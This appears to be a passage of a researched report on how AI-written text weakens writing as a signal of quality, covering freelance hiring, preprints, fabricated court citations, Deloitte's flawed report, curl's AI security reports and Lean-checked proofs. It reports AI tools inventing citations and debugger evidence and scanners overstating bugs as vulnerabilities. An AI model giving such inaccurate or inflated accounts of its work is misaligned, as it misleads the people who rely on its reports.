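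Siddiq and Zhang also saw each profile and price only as they stood in March 2026, but used them to explain hiring as far back as 2021. They could reconstruct only the client feedback for each date. If freelancers in exposed fields rewrote their profiles more often than those in other fields, the comparison could be misleading.

### Scientific papers

Editors and reviewers also use writing as a rough guide to quality. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 to see how AI had affected both the number of papers and the link between a paper's writing and its quality.

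The scientists who wrote these papers rarely say whether they used AI, so the researchers had to infer it. They took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two sets. They then flagged newer abstracts whose words looked more like the rewritten set. They counted a scientist as an AI user from their first flagged paper onwards.

After that point, scientists posted more papers than similar colleagues with no flagged papers. The increase was 36% on a server for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% on one for biology and 60% on one for the social sciences. The increase ranged from 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia. The researchers used names and institutions as a rough guide to whether someone was a native English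 speaker. The pattern is consistent with AI saving the most time for those who find writing in English hardest.

AI may not have caused all of the increase. Scientists entering a productive period write more papers, so they have more chances to have one flagged. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

The study measured the complexity of the writing with a standard formula based on the length of words and sentences. It judged the quality of preprints posted since 2023 by whether they had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among those flagged as probably written with AI help.

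Publication is an imperfect measure of quality, especially over a short period. A preprint from early 2024 had only a few months to get through peer review, which takes years in some fields. The researchers therefore also looked at reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, and found the same reversal. Using scores avoids the timing problem, but reviewers could still have marked down good research because they disliked prose that sounded like a chatbot.

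The detection method may also have contributed to the reversal. It misses authors who edit AI text heavily, so the flagged papers probably overrepresent authors who edited little. Among these papers, the most complex prose may be the prose that nobody revised, and authors who don't revise may be careless in other ways. Similarly, the AI-written proposals on Freelancer.com that took the least time scored highest for tailoring. If this explanation is right, complex writing became a sign that the author had paid little attention to the text, and AI did not make the research itself worse.

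The abstracts date from when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the usual tools. Today's models write differently and can help with the analysis as well as the prose, so the detector may not work on papers written in 2026, and the reversal may not appear in them.

### What replaces writing

Reputation is the easiest substitute for a tailored proposal, because sites already display it. On Freelancer.com, the value of a better reputation rose by about two-thirds as the value of a tailored proposal fell. Cui and colleagues found a much smaller shift in 2023, when a freelancer's rank by past reviews became about 5% more important for getting a conversation with an employer and no more important for getting an offer. Part of the later rise on Freelancer.com may have come from crowding. Applications per job had more than doubled, and the site lists applicants largely by reputation, so employers may never have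 reached those further down.

Newcomers lose from this change because a good proposal was one of the few ways for someone with no reviews to stand out. The share of applications from people who had never been hired on the site rose from 13% to 21%. Cui and colleagues warn that relying on past reviews favours established workers.

Kusumegi and colleagues fear that science editors who can no longer learn much from the writing will rely instead on pedigree, meaning the author's name and university. That would undo some of AI's benefit to scientists who struggle with English, since many of them work outside the most famous institutions. Their data do not test this prediction.

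Tests and trial jobs are fairer to people without a record. Galdin and Silbert suggest screening that applicants cannot game with AI, or more short contracts in which employers learn about people by working with them. A trial gives the employer a small track record, the kind of evidence Goldman favoured. But even at $5 per person, testing 60 applicants would cost $300, far more than the roughly $110 that a typical job in the study paid. Employers can therefore afford to test only a shortlist, and they still need a way to choose it.

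Many people will pay for better evidence. Cowgill and colleagues asked evaluators how much they would spend on a background check or market research, and the average rose from $37.27 to $39.37 when the writer had used ChatGPT. Employers could also have applicants write under supervision. Evidence from recruiters who knew that a letter was unaided suggests this would restore some of writing's old value, but it would again disadvantage people whose English is weaker than their work.

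AI can read applications as easily as it writes them, but it has its own biases. Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' letters without labelling the ones it had helped with, and it consistently gave those letters higher marks. Siddiq and Zhang cite a study by Xu and others in which hiring systems built on a language model favoured CVs that the same model had written. An applicant could then gain an advantage by guessing which model the employer uses and writing a CV with it.

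A Wharton economist points out in Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* that a letter also used to show that the applicant wanted that particular job. A skills test cannot show this, but a limit on applications might. Freelancer.com already limits free members to six applications a month, while a plan costing $8.95 a month allows 100. For someone with only six, each application uses up a chance to apply elsewhere, even if AI writes the proposal in seconds.

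## Case reports of AI work that passed readers and then met a check

Case reports can show whether a particular piece of writing was sound, which records of whom employers hired rarely do. In law, consulting, software and mathematics, people have accepted AI work, or a claim about it, that somebody else later checked.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. A language model can invent a decision and cite it in the right format, with plausible names and a quotation. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* describes the best-known early example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline in New York. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers challenged the citations, the passenger's lawyers submitted copies of the decisions,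 which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such cases. He includes only cases in which the court found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He had listed 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. The database grew by about five cases a day between those dates, although some additions may be older decisions that he found later.

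Nimat Shahid asked a Georgia trial court to reopen her divorce because, she said, her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before giving notice by publication, which means printing a notice instead of delivering the papers. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, cited fictitious cases in reply. The judge did not notice, ruled for the husband and put two of those citations into the order, as Freed (2025) explains in *Georgia court confronts lawyers’ apparent use of AI*.

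Shahid's lawyer noticed the fake cases and raised them on appeal, according to FindLaw. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia threw out the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and penalized Lynch. Freed calls the use of AI "apparent", so a chatbot likely invented the cases, but this is not certain.

The judge and Lynch both had legal training, and looking up a citation takes a few minutes and very little legal skill. They believed the citations because they lacked the time or motive to check them, not because they lacked the knowledge. Shahid's lawyer had a strong motive to check because Shahid had just lost. The members of the Polish examining committee were experts too, but AI-written judgments at first seemed legally valid to them.

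Some courts now require the check in advance. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions that one US state changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review an IT system that automatically penalises people on welfare, for example by pausing their payments. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its 237-page final report on 4 July 2025.

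Officials had looked at the footnotes before then. DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI*, a set of internal papers published under freedom of information law, includes an email of 1 July that lists 12 formatting problems. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. It did not mention that some of the cited works did not exist. The invented books had no links, so testing links could not have exposed them.

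Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. He read that Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, had written a book outside her field. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that he had never heard of the book and thought it "sounded preposterous". Rudge alerted the media, and on 22 August a journalist sent DEWR a list of errors. Anyone could have searched a library catalogue for the book, but Rudge knew enough about the field to be suspicious, as the kimono consultant did.

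Deloitte replied the same day that it stood by its findings and that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources", but its own corrections suggest a bigger problem. In six footnotes, it replaced Crawford's nonexistent book with a chapter she wrote with two colleagues. It also replaced a nonexistent article about social security with a real one about Australia's information commissioner, from a different journal and year.

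Deloitte also said that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist pointed out that the report misspelled a federal judge's name and quoted the judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs. DEWR staff checked the references line by line and noted problems ranging from a wrong publication year to a cited report that "does not exist".

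According to DEWR's second release, also titled *Documents released under FOI*, Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had likely contributed to the errors. DEWR had agreed to Deloitte using AI to analyse computer code. It complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors, and demanded the final instalment back.

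Deloitte refunded that instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the contract. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that staff had not followed its review processes. According to *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the corrected version leaves out more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and discloses that AI was used. The Department of Finance told a Senate hearing that it had also first learned of the errors from the media, according to a press release from the Greens (2025), an opposition party.

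Deloitte maintains that the corrections do not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, since an invented footnote doesn't show that the analysis of the IT system was wrong. But if the findings hold without those references, the references never supported them and only made the report look better researched. Footnotes used to take enough work to be a sign that the author had read something, but AI can now produce them with little effort.

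### Security reports to curl

curl is free software that transfers data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars and televisions, with perhaps thirty billion installations, and a small team maintains it. The project started a bounty in 2019, paying people who reported security flaws. During 2025 and early 2026, it received a flood of reports that looked professional and described flaws that did not exist.

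Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl, examines an AI-generated vulnerability report in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The report attributed the flaw to a function that does not exist in curl. It described a crash that does not happen and included, as evidence, an invented session in a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. The maintainers generally did not believe such reports, though the people who sent them may have. They still had to check each one, because any of them could have described a real flaw affecting billions of devices. Curl's bug bounty ended on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) described ending it as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

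The reports soon improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that false reports were no longer a problem. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood. Reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

Ending the bounty may have helped, because people then had less reason to send reports they had not checked. But developers from many other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, so better AI is probably a large part of the explanation. By October, Stenberg described false reports as "practically gone" in *ignore the slop* (2026). Hundreds of reports had arrived in the previous few months, all written with some help from AI, and they were typically accurate but much too long.

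AI systems still often exaggerate the importance of what they find. In 2026 the curl team checked the results of two scans of its code by Anthropic's AI systems, one by a model called Mythos and the other by a service called OSS Scanner.

| | Mythos, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
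| Not bugs | 3 | 4 |

Of the second scan's 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real problems, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by the team's standards. The fix recommended in one of the four mistaken findings would have replaced correct code with code that had the flaw the finding described. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, still judged the reports to be high quality, though "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Human reporters also struggle with this distinction. The team had recently raised its threshold for a vulnerability, so the 11% is not directly comparable with the earlier 15% to 16%.

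Better reports have made more work for the maintainers. Someone who knows the code can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but a plausible report can take hours or days to assess. By mid-2026 reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost every day on them. About ten arrived each day during one week in October, according to *Daniel's week* for October 24, 2026.

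The curl project now handles reports of minor flaws in public so that more people can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. The team has also limited each contributor to two open code proposals at a time, after a steep rise in proposals made with AI. Stenberg suspects that some contributors do not understand the code their AI agents wrote.

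### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the hundreds of mathematical problems Paul Erdős posed. In October 2025 another mathematician, Mark Sellke, posted that GPT-5 had identified ten that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

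Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), "open" on the website means only that Bloom does not know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

GPT-5 had usefully found solutions that Bloom, who keeps the list, had missed. The announcement was wrong because it described problems "listed as open" as "unsolved". Most readers could not have known the difference, but Bloom, who had chosen the label, spotted the mistake at once. The episode is a poor guide to what AI can do now. Epoch AI, a research group, has since turned Erdős problems into a formal test of mathematical ability. Of the 1,217 problems on Bloom's site, 652 are still unsolved.

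### Proofs that a computer checks

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. An internal version of Claude found the proof. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model also wrote the 70-page paper and a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean, which runs to about 73,000 lines. Less than four hours after Anthropic's release, OpenAI released its own proof, with 440,000 lines of Lean.

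The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, they are

determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

In a larger table, each product uses one number from every row and every column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the other half. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 quintillion products, but mathematicians have long known a shortcut for the determinant that avoids computing each one. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut that uses only addition and multiplication. The two proofs settle that question but not the more famous P versus NP problem, because ordinary computers are not limited to adding and multiplying, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains.

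In Lean, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program at the core of Lean then checks whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. It rejects the proof if any step does not.

Lean accepts a proof only if it has no gaps, however well or badly it is written. A human reviewer might skim a step that reads smoothly, and people are especially likely to miss errors when errors are rare, but Lean checks every line equally strictly. Mathematicians could therefore rely on the VP ≠ VNP result before any of them had read the whole argument.

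People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two proofs, points out that Lean cannot detect whether an author has left out an assumption or changed a definition. For example, no one has proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly defined "prime" as "odd number" in Lean, the claim would be easy to prove and Lean would accept the proof, but the original claim about primes would remain unproved.

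VP ≠ VNP has a similar trap. In some number systems 1 + 1 = 0, so adding and subtracting are the same. The permanent then equals the determinant and is easy to compute, which means that a proof for those systems has to use a different formula. If an author left these systems out of the formal theorem, Lean would accept the proof, but it would not justify the title of Anthropic's paper, *VP ≠ VNP over every field*. ("Field" is the technical term for this kind of number system.)

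Checking the theorem and its definitions is much less work than checking 73,000 lines of proof. A second proof also helps, because readers can compare the two formal theorems, and separate efforts are less likely to contain the same mistake.

### What still needs human judgement

Even when a proof is correct, it can be unclear who deserves credit for it. Anthropic's paper lists Claude as its only author, although the company's researchers helped improve the presentation, according to Faisal. The dispute over the Erdős problems was about who had solved them, not whether the solutions were correct.

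A proof checker can confirm that an author has used an earlier theorem correctly, but it can't determine who first had the idea or how much of the new argument depends on it. To judge that, people need to know the field's history, as Bloom did. Someone who doesn't know how much a proof relies on earlier work may overestimate what the AI did on its own, and then expect too much of it on a problem with no such work to build on.

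People also have to judge how important a result is, because checking a proof in Lean doesn't establish that. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur said the VP ≠ VNP work went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, but that it would take more research to learn how widely the new methods apply.

### Caught errors and uncaught ones

These cases show how bad work gets past people and how a check can catch it. They do not show how often either happens, because an error appears in a case report only if somebody caught it and made it public. For court filings,

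recorded cases = filings × share with invented citations × share of those caught and recorded

Charlotin's database counts only the cases that courts catch and record, so the count alone can't show how common invented citations are. Suppose that lawyers submit a million filings, 1% contain invented citations, and courts catch and record a tenth of those. The database gains 1,000 cases. If the share with invented citations then halves, but courts become three times as likely to catch and record them, it gains 1,500. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the count can rise while the error rate falls. The count could also stay steady while the problem grows.

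Some errors are also much easier to catch than others. A court can check in minutes whether a cited case exists, but it is harder to show that a lawyer has misread a real one. The Deloitte report contained both kinds of problem. Nobody could defend the invented book for long. But when the journalist said that Deloitte had used a real scholar's work to support a recommendation that the work argued against, Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic", and the two sides never settled it. Collections of cases therefore probably contain too many invented sources relative to subtle misreadings. The word-based detector used on AI-assisted manuscripts similarly misses authors who edit heavily.

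Good AI work, such as a consultant's report whose footnotes are all real, rarely becomes a case report. AI-written proofs of famous conjectures are an exception, but they are as unrepresentative of everyday AI work as the scandals are.

Tests can supply the missing rates. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which AI legal research tools that look up sources still gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those rates cover only the answers of the tools tested. The tools may have improved since, and lawyers can correct an answer before filing. The curl figures are also rates, because the team assessed all 45 findings, not only the ones that looked suspicious. To get a comparable figure for courts, researchers would need to check every citation in a random sample of filings.
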